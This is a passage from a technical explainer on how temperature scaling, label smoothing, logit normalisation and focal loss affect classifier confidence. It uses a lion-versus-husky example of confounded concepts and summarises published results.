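| Lion on snow | husky | 8 | 99.97% | 91.3% |
| Lion in faint desert | lion | 7 | 99.91% | 88.7% |

Temperature scaling shrinks all logits by the same factor, but it does not reduce confidence by the same amount for every image. Confidence falls by 5.0 percentage points for the lion in desert and 8.6 for the lion on snow, which widens the gap between them from 0.03 points to 3.7. The wider gap does not signal the conflict in the lion on snow, because confidence falls even further, by 11.2 points, for the lion in faint desert, which has no conflict. The larger drops come from smaller logits, whatever made them smaller.

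The original scale $c$ does not affect the calibrated figures. Calibration sets the odds on agreement inputs at 19 to 1. The conflict logit is 0.8 times the agreement logit, so the odds on conflict inputs become $19^{0.8}$, or about 10.5 to 1. If training had stopped at $c = 0.1$, the model's confidence before calibration would have been 73% on agreement inputs and 69% on conflict inputs. The best temperature would then be 0.34, and temperature scaling would *raise* the confidence that a lion on snow is a husky from 69% to 91%.

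The outcome depends on the share of wrong labels in the calibration set:

| Wrong calibration labels | Best $T$ at $c = 1$ | Agreement confidence | Conflict confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.2 | 99% | 97.5% |
| 5% | 3.4 | 95% | 91% |
| 20% | 7.2 | 80% | 75% |

More label noise makes the model less confident about the lion on snow, but only because the labels on ordinary photographs are less reliable.

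Fitting the temperature to many human labels per example, instead of one, can raise it considerably. Dogah used CIFAR-10H, a set of small photographs with about 51 human labels each. The temperature that best matched the full spread of labels was 1.26 to 1.32 times the temperature fitted to single labels. On sentence pairs whose logical relation people often dispute, the ratio was about 2.2 to 3.5. Single labels left out real disagreement between people, so fitting to them softened the models' predictions too little.

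Repeated labels would not help in the same way with the lions and huskies. If fifty people label a clear photograph of a lion in the desert, they will all answer "lion", whether they think the label refers to the animal or the background. Any disagreement would come from blurred or difficult photographs. A temperature that matched that disagreement perfectly would still contain no information about conflict inputs.

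### When the calibration set contains no mistakes

If every label in the two-feature calibration set is correct, the model makes no mistakes on it, and its log loss is $\ln(1 + e^{-10/T})$, which keeps falling as $T$ approaches zero. Mattei and Loureiro prove that, in general, lowering the temperature always reduces the loss of a model that classifies the whole calibration set correctly, so the best temperature is in effect zero. A lower temperature pushes the model's confidence towards 100% on both the lion in desert and the lion on snow. At $T = 0.5$ the model is already 99.99999% confident that the lion on snow is a husky.

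The researchers give two possible explanations for a perfect score on the calibration set. The model may have learned a relationship that has no exceptions, in which case full confidence is right. They think it more likely that the calibration set is too small to include any examples the model gets wrong, in which case temperature scaling will make the model more overconfident.

Concept ambiguity makes the first explanation more plausible than usual. If the labels are clean and every lion stands in desert, the background rule has no exceptions in the data, and a larger calibration set from the same source would not contain any either. Full confidence is then correct for that source, but it is a mistake to rely on it for a photograph that the source would never produce.

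Mattei and Loureiro mention two precautions. The first is to forbid temperatures below 1, so that calibration cannot make the model more confident than it was. In the example, this leaves the lion on snow at 99.97%. The second is to regularise the fit, for instance with a form of Laplace smoothing. A simple version adds one imaginary correct prediction and one imaginary mistake to the calibration results. With 1,000 real photographs, all classified correctly, the target confidence becomes 1,001/1,002, the best temperature is about 1.45, and the lion on snow gets 99.6%. With only 100 photographs, the temperature is about 2.2 and the lion on snow gets 97.6%. This caution about a small sample is sensible, but it makes the model's confidence about the lion on snow depend on how many ordinary photographs the developer collected.

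### The same confidence for either intended concept

Suppose two developers use the photographs from the 5% example. One wants an animal detector and the other wants a background detector. The two concepts agree on every training and calibration photograph, so the developers have identical labels, including the wrong ones. They train the same model, find the same temperature, and get the same answer, "husky" with 91% confidence, for a lion on snow.

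| Intended concept | Accuracy on conflict inputs | Confidence on conflict inputs | Error in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 95% | 91% | 4 points too low |
| Animal | 5% | 91% | 86 points too high |

The accuracies assume that 5% of the labels on conflict inputs would also be wrong. The model is slightly underconfident for the developer who wants the background, but almost always wrong and still very confident for the one who wants the animal. Both developers followed the procedure correctly and measured an ECE of zero on their calibration data.

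No single confidence could be calibrated for both developers. If each concept is equally likely to be the intended one, the average accuracy on conflict inputs is 50%, so 50% would be a reasonable confidence. It would also limit the error to 45 points in either direction. But temperature scaling can lower the confidence for the lion on snow to 50% only as the temperature approaches infinity, which would also lower the confidence for every lion in desert to 50%.

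*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) lists similar limits in general terms. One global temperature cannot correct miscalibration that differs between domains or classes, and the calibration set has to match the data the model will later be used on. Miscalibration can differ between classes in ordinary data too. *Estimating Classification Confidence Using Kernel Densities* (2022) describes a protein classifier for which temperature scaling improved calibration on one class but worsened it on another that needed more softening. The developer could see this problem because the calibration set contained examples of both classes, whereas the animal developer can't see the problem with lions on snow because the calibration set contains none.

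### Whether the order of inputs can change

A threshold separates conflict inputs from agreement inputs only if the two groups rank differently by confidence. Many claim that temperature scaling cannot change this ranking, and with two classes this is correct. In the two-feature example, rescaling the logits left the AUROC unchanged. *Parametric Scaling Law of Tuning Bias in Conformal Prediction* (2025) includes a formal proof.

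With three or more classes the claim is wrong. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, give the general formula. If $z_{\max}$ is the largest logit, the confidence is

$$\frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j} e^{-(z_{\max} - z_j)/T}}$$

where the sum is over all the other classes. The order of two inputs now depends on how several terms add up. For example, suppose a classifier for huskies, lions and giraffes gives two photographs these logits:

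| Photograph | Logits (husky, lion, giraffe) | Confidence at $T = 1$ | Confidence at $T = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $(3.3, 0, 0)$ | 93.1% | 60.0% |
| B | $(5, 2.5, -10)$ | 92.4% | 69.4% |

At $T = 1$ the model is slightly more confident about A because A's sum is smaller. A's two terms of 0.037 add up to 0.074, while B's sum is 0.082, nearly all of it from "lion". At $T = 3$ each of A's terms has grown to 0.333, for a total of 0.666, but B's total is only 0.441 because "giraffe" still contributes almost nothing. Above a temperature of about 1.15, the model is more confident about B than about A.

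The same effect appears in two ten-class predictions from *Useful Confidence Measures* (2022). Both give the top class 90%, but one gives the remaining 10% to a single other class and the other divides it equally among all nine. At $T = 2$, the top probability falls to 75% in the first and 50% in the second. A higher temperature raises small probabilities relative to large ones, so the top class loses more when the remainder is spread over many classes. Kubaty, Szatkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks*, also note that temperature scaling does not preserve the ranking of inputs by confidence. To change a model's calibration without changing that ranking, they used a function of the top confidence alone.

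Researchers disagree somewhat about how much these changes matter. Rabanser and Papernot argue that they affect only a "vanishingly small subset" of inputs, because the confidence curves of two inputs cross only at isolated temperatures. But once two inputs swap places, they stay swapped until their curves cross again, if they ever do. The number of swapped pairs therefore depends on how many crossings lie between 1 and the chosen temperature, and that number need not be small. *PAC Confidence Sets for Deep Neural Networks via Calibrated Prediction* (2020) reports that temperature scaling shortened confidence sets, which are lists of classes meant to include the right one, and attributes this practical benefit to the reordering. For failure prediction, however, Rabanser and Papernot's experiments support their conclusion that the benefit is small.

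Even extensive reordering would not identify the conflict inputs, because the reordering depends only on how the model divides probability among the classes. Photograph B, for which the model ranks "husky" first, "lion" second and "giraffe" far behind, could be a lion on snow if the model gives the animal some weight. It could also be a blurred photograph of a sandy-coloured husky on snow, where the concepts do not conflict. If the two photographs produce the same logits, they get the same confidence at every temperature.

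The direction of the change is also unhelpful. A conflict between two concepts usually involves two particular classes, as in photograph B, and a temperature above 1 moves such inputs up the ranking relative to inputs like A. A temperature below 1 moves them down, but the developer would get one only if the model were underconfident on the calibration set, which has nothing to do with the conflict. If the trained network's output does not depend on the animal at all, a lion and a husky on the same snow get the same logits, and no temperature can separate them.

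## What does label smoothing do to confidence?

Label smoothing changes the training labels instead of the finished model's outputs. An ordinary label gives the correct class a target probability of 1 and every other class 0. Label smoothing takes a share $\alpha$ of that probability and divides it equally among all $K$ classes, including the correct one:

$$s_k = (1-\alpha)\,y_k + \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

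Here $y_k$ is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. With two classes and a smoothing of 0.1, the targets are 95% and 5%. With 1,000 classes, they are 90.01% for the labelled class and 0.01% for each of the rest. The network trains on the usual log loss, with these targets in place of the original labels.

Christian Szegedy and colleagues introduced label smoothing to improve an image network's accuracy on ImageNet. *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* (Xia, Laurent and colleagues, 2024) says it is now so common in ImageNet training that papers often don't mention it. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) reports that it lowers the calibration error of language models fine-tuned to follow instructions, with a negligible effect on accuracy.

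### A uniformly softened target

Suppose that people label some kind of photograph "lion" with a true frequency $\pi_{\text{lion}}$. Averaged over those labels, the smoothed target for each class is

$$(1-\alpha)\,\pi_k + \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

and the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal it. With two classes and $\alpha = 0.1$, a true frequency of 99% becomes a target of 94.1%, and 70% becomes 68%. The target for the top class depends only on that class's true frequency and rises with it. A network that fitted the smoothed targets perfectly would therefore be less confident about every input but would rank the inputs in the same order as before.

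This applies only to the kinds of input that occur in training. The training data has no photographs like the lion on snow, so smoothing sets no target for it, and the model's confidence there depends on what it learned from the other photographs.

In the two-feature example, smoothing by 0.1 gives every training photograph a target of 95% for its labelled class, and the model calls a lion on snow a husky with 91% confidence. Temperature scaling gave the same figures when 5% of the calibration labels were wrong. The figures match because smoothing by 0.1 has the same average effect on the loss as replacing 10% of the labels with a random choice between the two classes, which would make 5% of all the labels wrong.

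| Smoothing $\alpha$ | Lion in desert | Lion on snow (answer: husky) | Lion in faint desert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 97.5% | 94.9% | 92.9% |
| 0.1 | 95% | 91.3% | 88.7% |
| 0.2 | 90% | 85.3% | 82.3% |
| 0.3 | 85% | 80.0% | 77.1% |

As with temperature scaling, the lion on snow still ranks above the lion in faint desert at every smoothing level. If the labels are clean, stronger smoothing also makes the model underconfident on ordinary photographs, because the model classifies all of them correctly at every level.

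### Better calibration and tighter clusters

Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019) showed in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* that label smoothing can calibrate a network about as well as temperature scaling. They compared the two methods on image classification and English-to-German translation, where the model predicts the next piece of a word.

| Task | ECE without either method | ECE with temperature scaling | ECE with label smoothing |
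|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 15.0% | 2.1% | 2.4% |
| ImageNet | 7.1% | 2.2% | 3.5% |
| Translation | 5.6% | 1.8% | 1.9% |

Ordinary training lets the correct logit grow far above the others and lets the incorrect logits differ freely. With smoothing, the loss is lowest when the correct logit exceeds every incorrect one by the same fixed gap. The smoothed targets give a gap of $\ln\left(1 + K(1-\alpha)/\alpha\right)$, which for $\alpha = 0.1$ is 2.9 with two classes and 9.1 with 1,000. The researchers also plotted activations from the network's last internal layer, just before the logits. With smoothing, examples of each class formed a tight cluster at roughly equal distances from the other classes, whereas the clusters were broad without it.

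A broad cluster contains information about how much each example resembles other classes. Without smoothing, the plots for two breeds of poodle and a tench (a fish) showed a continuous range between the poodles and the tench, so a viewer could in principle have measured how tench-like a particular poodle was. Smoothing "virtually erased" this information. This hurt knowledge distillation, in which one network's outputs are used to train another. On handwritten digits, a teacher network trained with smoothing made fewer errors than one trained without it (0.59% against 0.67%), but its student made more (0.91% against 0.74%).

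*Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation* (2021) reproduced the tight clusters but argued that smoothing also helps by pushing similar classes further apart, which makes them easier to distinguish. This separation doesn't restore the differences between members of one class. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *MaxSup* that smoothing reduced a measure of variation within classes from 0.331 to 0.254 on ImageNet validation images. They then trained a new output layer on each network's internal features to classify CIFAR-10 images. Accuracy was 81.4% with features from a network trained without smoothing and 74.6% with features from one trained with it.

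A lion on snow can get lower confidence than a husky on snow only if the logits keep some trace of the image's resemblance to lions. Label smoothing tends to remove such traces from the logits of training examples. Its effect on new images is less clear, because Müller and colleagues found that the clusters spread out again on validation images.

### Why smoothing suppresses correct predictions most

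A perfectly fitted network would keep its ranking of inputs, but real networks fit some inputs better than others. Xia and colleagues examined the gradient of the loss with respect to each logit to find out how smoothing affects these inputs differently. Let $p_k$ be the model's probability for class $k$ and $\pi_k$ the true probability. The ordinary loss has the gradient

$$p_k - \pi_k$$

Smoothing replaces $\pi_k$ with the softened target, so the gradient becomes

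$$p_k - \left[(1-\alpha)\,\pi_k + \frac{\alpha}{K}\right]$$

Subtracting the first expression from the second gives the part that smoothing adds:

$$\alpha\,\pi_k - \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so a positive value pushes the logit down. For the class that the model predicts, $\pi_k$ is the probability that the prediction is right, or $1 - P_{\text{error}}$. The extra push down on the top logit is therefore

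$$\alpha\,(1 - P_{\text{error}}) - \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

The term $\alpha/K$ is the same for every logit, and adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the softmax output, so the differences between inputs come from $P_{\text{error}}$. With 1,000 classes and $\alpha = 0.1$, the push is 0.095 for a prediction with a 5% chance of error and 0.050 for one with a 50% chance.

Suppose a partly trained network is 90% confident about each of two photographs, but its prediction is much more likely to be right for the first than for the second. Label smoothing lowers the top logit more for the first. The network can then end up more confident about the second, but a user who wants to reject mistakes needs the opposite ranking.

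Zhou and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by rewriting the loss. Smoothing adds a penalty of

$$\alpha\left(z_{\text{correct}} - \frac{1}{K}\sum_k z_k\right)$$

to the ordinary loss, where $z_{\text{correct}}$ is the logit of the labelled class. If the prediction is right, this is also the top logit, and the penalty reduces the model's confidence. If the prediction is wrong, the penalty pushes down a logit that is already too low and leaves the wrong one at the top. The researchers split the penalty into the part that compares the correct logit with smaller ones and the part that compares it with larger ones. On ImageNet, the first part alone raised accuracy from 74.21% to 75.98%, slightly more than full smoothing did, and the second part alone lowered it to 73.63%. Their own method, MaxSup, always penalises the top logit, and it reached 76.12%.

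The gradient describes only one moment in training, so it does not prove how the trained network will behave. Xia and colleagues therefore compared the top logits of right and wrong predictions that had similar confidence, using images outside the training set. The top logits were similar in an ordinary network, but in a smoothed network the wrong predictions had higher ones, as the analysis suggests. Label smoothing harmed ranking less on simple tables of customer data, perhaps because the networks could fit most of those examples well.

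When concepts are confounded, the imbalance has no particular connection with the conflict. A network that has learned either concept can correctly classify all but the noisy or difficult training photographs. Almost all of these photographs then get the same extra push, and MaxSup's penalty is identical to ordinary smoothing's. Conflict inputs are not in the training set, so smoothing affects them only by changing weights that they share with the training photographs.

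### A test with photographs and sketches

Xia and colleagues tested what smoothing does on inputs that a network fits poorly. They combined 40,000 ImageNet photographs with 50,889 sketches of objects from the same 1,000 classes, then ran several versions of ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network, on the combined set. The versions had trained only on photographs, each with a different amount of smoothing. For each version, they accepted the 10% of predictions with the highest confidence, about 9,090, and counted the mistakes.

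| Smoothing | Accepted photographs | Error rate on them | Accepted sketches | Error rate on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7,940 | 1.2% | 1,148 | 6.4% |
| 0.1 | 7,422 | 2.3% | 1,666 | 17.8% |
| 0.2 | 6,808 | 3.3% | 2,280 | 24.1% |
| 0.3 | 6,726 | 3.8% | 2,362 | 27.4% |

The test always accepts the 10% of images with the highest confidence, so a uniform drop in confidence would not have changed this table, and smoothing must have changed how the images rank. The share of sketches among the accepted images doubled, from 13% without smoothing to 26% at 0.3. Some of the added sketches were classified correctly, but the number of accepted mistakes on sketches rose from 74 to 647. Smoothing increased these mistakes, but it lowered the error rate over the whole mixed set when no images were rejected.

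A vision transformer showed the same pattern more weakly. Its error rate on accepted sketches rose from 6.3% without smoothing to 11.9% with smoothing of 0.1 and 20.0% with smoothing of 0.3. The problem also appeared on ordinary photographs alone. To keep errors to 1%, the smoothed ResNet-50 models had to reject nearly everything.

Calibration can improve while ranking gets worse, because ECE compares average confidence with average accuracy. On CIFAR-10 images with added noise, blur and similar corruptions, Zhou and colleagues found that smoothing lowered the ECE from 26.0% to 15.8%. Results on more realistic shifts, such as a change of hospital scanner, are mixed. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) tested eight tasks and found no consistent benefit from smoothing alone. Smoothing combined with a penalty on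 overly concentrated predictions gave the lowest ECE of any training method tested on seven of the eight tasks, before any post-hoc adjustment.

A sketch of a lion is a shifted input. It lacks the colour and fur texture of a photograph, but it doesn't usually contain a feature that the training data associated with another class, as a conflict input does. We therefore can't learn from this experiment how smoothing changes confidence on a conflict input such as a lion on snow. The experiment is evidence against the idea that smoothing makes a network especially cautious about anything unlike its training data, since many of the sketches moved up the ranking.

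Smoothing's effect on conflict inputs probably depends on which features the network uses. If the network responds only to the background, smoothing lowers its confidence equally for a lion and a husky on the same snow. If it also uses the animal, the conflict may make its logits unusual, and smoothing could move such photographs up or down the ranking.

### What logit normalisation can recover

Much of the lost ranking is recoverable without retraining. Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, proposed a post-hoc method called logit normalisation. It subtracts the average logit $\mu$ from every logit, divides by a measure of their overall size, and uses the largest result as the confidence score:

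$$\text{score} = \frac{z_{\max} - \mu}{\left(\sum_k |z_k - \mu|^p\right)^{1/p}}$$

The developer chooses $p$ by testing how well the score separates right from wrong predictions on held-out images. On ImageNet, fewer than 500 labelled images were enough. The choice of $p$ never changes the predicted class.

Softmax depends on the differences between logits, whereas this score depends on their proportions. Consider two images and a classifier with ten classes, where the logits already average zero:

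| Image | Top logit | Second logit | Other eight logits | Softmax confidence | Normalised score ($p = 4$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3 | −1 each | 87% | 0.97 |
| B | 9 | 7 | −2 each | 88% | 0.92 |

The gap between the top two logits is 2 in both cases, so softmax gives the images almost the same confidence. Normalisation gives B a lower score because its second logit is 78% of its top one, compared with 60% for A. In a smoothed network, wrong predictions tend to have higher top logits than right ones with the same softmax confidence, so they often resemble B. Normalisation moves them down the ranking and partly reverses the effect of smoothing. Normalisation made little difference to the ordinary networks that Xia and colleagues tested, because their top logits added no information about correctness beyond the softmax confidence.

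Cattelan and Silva tried the method on 84 existing ImageNet classifiers and found worthwhile gains on 58. The worst of the classifiers they examined in detail improved from 0.44 to 0.17, on a scale where 0 is a perfect ranking of right and wrong predictions and 1 is a random one. The method also helped on corrupted images. With moderate corruption, a user who wanted a ResNet-50's original accuracy could accept 59% of its predictions instead of 52%. Cattelan and Silva suspected that smoothing was one cause of the poor rankings, but they attributed the improvement to correcting underconfidence in general. Xia and colleagues consider this explanation incomplete because it doesn't show why right and wrong predictions should respond differently.

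Normalisation is only a partial fix, even for a smoothed network. In one of Xia and colleagues' street scenes, a large group of wrongly labelled pixels still had some of the highest confidence scores afterwards.

Normalisation has more difficulty with concept ambiguity. Like temperature scaling, it can reorder inputs using information already in the logits, but it cannot add information about a concept the network never used. An image of a lion on snow might have high logits for both "lion" and "husky" if the network gives the animal some weight, as image B does for its top two classes. Normalisation might then lower the lion image's score, but it would do the same for a blurred husky with similar logits.

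With only two classes, normalisation removes even this possibility. Subtracting the average turns the two logits into $z/2$ and $-z/2$, so the score is $2^{-1/p}$ for every photograph.

### When smoothing removes a concept from the model

Smoothing can make a model ignore one of the concepts, so its confidence cannot reflect a conflict between them. In the earlier example where backgrounds varied in strength, a finite target made the linear model rely on the animal, which had the same value in every lion photograph. In *For Better or For Worse?*, Chidambaram and Ge (2024) prove a general version of this for linear models with two classes. They divide the features into a group that varies little within each class and a group that varies more. As the variation in the steadier group shrinks towards zero, smoothing drives the weights on the other group towards zero.

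The reason, as in the earlier example, is that a varying feature moves some photographs away from the target logit, which is 2.94 for $\alpha = 0.1$. Under ordinary training with weight decay, by contrast, the more variable group receives at least half of the total squared weight if it separates the classes by a wider margin.

Label smoothing may lead a classifier to rely on a feature that is steady in the training data but missing from the test data. Chidambaram and Ge trained a linear classifier on CIFAR-10 photographs of aeroplanes and cars after changing the red value of the top left pixel to $0.1$ for one class and $-0.1$ for the other. The test photographs kept their original pixels. At every level of smoothing up to 0.75, the classifier relied heavily on that one pixel and had a high test error. With weight decay instead of smoothing, the error was much lower.

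They reported errors but not confidence. A short calculation shows why smoothing might fail to keep confidence down here. Suppose a model uses only the pixel and reaches the 95% target in training. Its logit is then 2.94 for a pixel value of 0.1, so its weight is 29.4. In the test photographs, a typical value is around 1 because of how the researchers scaled the images. The logit would then be about 29, which means practically 100% confidence based on a pixel that has nothing to do with the object. The 95% target limits confidence only on photographs like those in training.

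In a second experiment, the researchers gave each class of handwritten digit its own faint background colour, then swapped the colours between digits in the test images to create conflict inputs. A small two-layer network again had high error at every level of smoothing and much lower error with weight decay. Weight decay worked partly because the colours were faint, so it is not a general solution. Both experiments were small, and the proof about weights covers only linear models.

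## What does focal loss do to confidence?

Focal loss keeps the original labels but multiplies the log loss on each training example by a factor that shrinks as the model fits the example better. If $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the labelled class, the loss is

$$-(1-p)^{\gamma} \ln p$$

The developer chooses $\gamma$. Setting it to zero gives ordinary log loss, and larger values strengthen the effect. With $\gamma = 3$, an example at $p = 20\%$ has its log loss of 1.61 multiplied by a factor of 0.51, while an example at $p = 90\%$ has its log loss of 0.105 multiplied by a factor of 0.001. This increases the ratio of the first loss to the second from 15 to about 7,800.

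Tsung-Yi Lin and colleagues introduced focal loss in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* (2017). A dense detector classifies a huge number of regions in each picture, nearly all of them background. Suppose it gives the right label a probability of 99% on each of 10,000 background regions and 10% on one region with an object. Under log loss, the background regions contribute about 100 in total and the object 2.3, so the easy regions dominate training. Under focal loss with $\gamma = 2$, the background regions contribute 0.01 in total and the object 1.9. The paper's detector, RetinaNet, was as fast as earlier one-stage detectors and more accurate than the best two-stage detectors.

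### From object detection to calibration

In *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020) proposed focal loss as a remedy for overconfidence. They trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with log loss and found that its log loss on test images began to rise late in training. The rise came entirely from images the network misclassified, because it grew increasingly confident in its mistakes.

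Focal loss slows this growth in confidence. On any single example, its gradient is the log-loss gradient multiplied by

$$g(p) = (1-p)^{\gamma} - \gamma\, p\,(1-p)^{\gamma-1} \ln p$$

With $\gamma = 3$, this multiplier is about 1 at $p = 25\%$, 0.38 at 50% and 0.004 at 90%. An example the model already fits well therefore has almost no further effect on the weights.

Mukhoti and colleagues also gave an explanation in terms of entropy. For $\gamma \geq 1$ they proved that, apart from a constant,

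$$\text{focal loss} \;\geq\; \text{KL}(y \,\|\, p) - \gamma H(p)$$

where $\text{KL}(y \,\|\, p)$ measures how far the model's probabilities are from the label and $H(p)$ is their entropy. A low value on the right requires probabilities that are both close to the label and fairly even. The bound describes a tendency, though, and not where training ends. With an ordinary label, only the labelled class's share of the entropy, $-p \ln p$, counts. For $\gamma = 3$ the right-hand side is then lowest at $p \approx 63\%$, but the focal loss itself is lowest at 100%.

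The loss often improved calibration considerably:

| Data and network | ECE with log loss | ECE with focal loss ($\gamma = 3$) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 4.35% | 1.48% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 17.52% | 5.13% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 15.32% | 1.87% |
| News articles, convolutional network | 17.92% | 8.67% |
| Film-review sentences, Tree-LSTM | 7.37% | 16.05% |

Focal loss made the network underconfident on the film reviews. On CIFAR-10, its calibration advantage over log loss disappeared after temperature scaling was applied to both ResNet-50s, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 1.35% for log loss and 1.42% for focal loss.

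Focal loss also made photographs of house numbers easier to detect as unfamiliar inputs for networks trained on CIFAR-10. With entropy as the score, the AUROC rose from 62% to 97% for one network and from 97% to 98% for another. But a house number resembles none of the training classes, unlike a lion on snow, which contains two features the network has learned well.

### Why the best probability is not the true one

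Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues (2020) proved in *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation* that focal loss with any $\gamma$ above zero, unlike log loss, is not generally lowest when the predicted probabilities match the true frequencies of the labels. A model that minimises focal loss perfectly still ranks the classes correctly, so it makes the best possible class decisions. With two classes, such a model is underconfident unless the true probabilities are 50% each or one of them is 100%.

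They also proved that a fixed formula recovers the true probabilities. If $q_k$ is the probability that minimises the focal loss for class $k$, the true probability is

$$\pi_k = \frac{h(q_k)}{\sum_j h(q_j)}, \qquad h(v) = \frac{v}{g(v)}$$

where $g$ is the gradient multiplier given above. Suppose people label a kind of photograph "lion" 95% of the time and $\gamma = 3$. The minimiser is about 69.2%. To check this, $g(0.692)$ is about 0.101 and $g(0.308)$ about 0.854, so the two values of $h$ are about 6.8 and 0.36, and $6.8/(6.8 + 0.36) = 95\%$.

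Training settles at the confidence where the gradients from right and wrong labels balance. There are 19 right labels for each wrong one, so the gradient from a wrong label must be 19 times as large as the gradient from a right one. Under log loss, this happens at a confidence of 95%. Focal loss shrinks the gradient from right labels so quickly as confidence rises that the balance comes at 69%.

In the two-feature example, with 5% of the training labels wrong, the model therefore classifies a lion in desert as a lion with 69% confidence, which corresponds to a logit of 0.81. The logit for a lion on snow is 0.8 times as large and has the opposite sign, so the model classifies it as a husky with 66% confidence.

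| $\gamma$ | Lion in desert | Lion on snow (answer: husky) | Lion in faint desert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (log loss) | 95% | 91% | 89% |
| 1 | 84% | 79% | 76% |
| 2 | 75% | 71% | 68% |
| 3 | 69% | 66% | 64% |
| 5 | 63% | 60% | 59% |

The model's confidence is 66% for a lion on snow, only slightly higher for an ordinary lion in desert, and lower for a hazy one, so the low confidence is not specific to the lion on snow. Applying the recovery formula to the $\gamma = 3$ row again gives 95%, 91% and 89%, the same figures as log loss.

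Small networks trained on plenty of data can come close to this theory's predictions. In *Functional Properties of the Focal-Entropy*, Shah, Cardone and Dytso (2026) trained a network with $\gamma = 1$ to tell whether a handwritten digit was a 1. Its only inputs were two coarse measures of where the ink lay, with 16 possible combinations. The network's probabilities were within 0.017 of the predicted minimiser.

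Larger networks can overfit and become too confident, which offsets the underconfidence that focal loss causes. Charoenphakdee and colleagues found that the recovery formula improved a 110-layer network's calibration on house numbers but worsened it on CIFAR-10, where there was less data. The best $\gamma$ on CIFAR-10 was 0 for 8 layers, 1 for 20 and 2 for 110, and it rose to 3 when they trained the 110-layer network on only a tenth of the data. Focal loss gave worse calibration than log loss on most of 30 further datasets. A good $\gamma$ therefore depends on how much the network overfits, which is unrelated to whether the training data confound two concepts.

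### A temperature built into training

Komisarenko and Kull (2024), in *Improving Calibration by Relating Focal Loss, Temperature Scaling, and Properness*, showed that focal loss is equivalent to raising the model's confidence by a fixed function and then applying a different loss, which, unlike focal loss, rewards true probabilities. Training fits the raised probabilities to the labels, so the network's original probabilities are underconfident on the training data. Overfitting pushes them towards overconfidence on new data, so the two errors can roughly cancel.

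With two classes, the confidence-raising step is almost exactly temperature scaling with

$$\frac{1}{T} \approx 0.95\gamma + 0.85$$

and the resulting probabilities differ by less than 0.001. For $\gamma = 3$ the formula gives $1/T \approx 3.7$. In the worked case, the true log-odds of 2.94 became a logit of 0.81, which is 3.6 times smaller. Shah and colleagues proved that the two-class minimiser always lies between the true probability softened at a temperature of $\gamma$ and the same probability softened at $\gamma + 1$.

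The match is looser with more classes. With three, Komisarenko and Kull found that the focal step and the closest temperature differed by up to 8 percentage points. Shah and colleagues showed that with four or more classes, focal loss can lower a very small probability while raising middling ones, so it does not always soften predictions uniformly. If a network gives a very small probability to the class that a rival concept favours, focal loss could make that probability even smaller.

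If no labels are wrong, focal loss sets no limit on confidence. For a large logit $z$ in favour of the right class, log loss is roughly $e^{-z}$ and focal loss is roughly $e^{-(\gamma+1)z}$. Both keep falling as $z$ grows, so confidence approaches 100% both on lions in desert and on lions on snow. This takes longer with focal loss because, late in training, the logit grows at about $1/(\gamma+1)$ of its speed under log loss.

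The max-margin result of Soudry and colleagues applies to losses that fall off in this way. In the earlier example where backgrounds varied in strength, a linear model trained with focal loss would therefore still come to rely on the background, whereas one trained with label smoothing would eventually rely on the animal. Mukhoti and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a linear model with two inputs and 10% wrong labels. Log loss and focal loss produced the same boundary between the classes, but focal loss gave smaller weights and made the model much less confident about its mistakes.

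### Hard examples and conflict inputs

Focal loss concentrates training on hard examples, meaning those whose labels the model gives a low probability during training. These are not necessarily the ambiguous ones. If every lion in the training set stands in desert, a model that has learned the background fits the clear photographs of lions as well as a model that has learned the animal. The hard examples are the photographs that are hazy, blurred or wrongly labelled, and none of these is hard because the two concepts disagree on it. The concepts do disagree on a lion on snow, but focal loss can't give that example more weight because it isn't in the training set.

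Better calibration is not evidence that focal loss gives its extra weight to ambiguous inputs. *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (Zhou, Gruber and colleagues, 2025) compares focal loss with inverse focal loss, which multiplies the log loss by $(1+p)^{\gamma}$ and so gives more weight to easy examples. Researchers have reported that inverse focal loss also improves calibration.

The objection is stronger if the training data contain a few conflict photographs. Suppose that 1% of the photographs in the two-feature example show a lion on snow or a husky in desert, labelled by the animal. At first the model learns the background and gets these photographs wrong. Its logit for a lion on snow starts to move towards "lion" only when a conflict photograph affects it about 80 times as strongly as an ordinary one. With log loss, this happens at about 99% confidence on ordinary photographs.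 With focal loss at $\gamma = 3$, it happens at about 80%. Focal loss can therefore change which feature the model learns, by giving conflict photographs more influence earlier in training.

*Using Focal Loss to Fight Shallow Heuristics* (Rajič, Stresec and colleagues, 2022) tested this idea on a language task in which a model must decide whether one sentence implies another. A common shortcut is to answer yes whenever the second sentence uses only words from the first. This fails on a pair such as "The judge thanked the lawyer" and "The lawyer thanked the judge". The main training set, MNLI, has about 433,000 pairs, but only about 250 contradict this shortcut or either of two similar ones. The researchers trained the language model BERT on MNLI, then tested it on HANS, a set in which the shortcuts give the right answer for half of the pairs.

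| $\gamma$ | Accuracy where shortcuts are right | Accuracy where shortcuts are wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (log loss) | 99.6% | 4.8% | 52.2% |
| 5 | 92.0% | 27.1% | 59.5% |
| 10 | 19.8% | 92.7% | 56.2% |

Focal loss improved overall accuracy, but at $\gamma = 10$ the model predicted "no" for most pairs of both kinds. Part of the improvement on conflict inputs may therefore come from a general shift towards "no" rather than from better sentence understanding.

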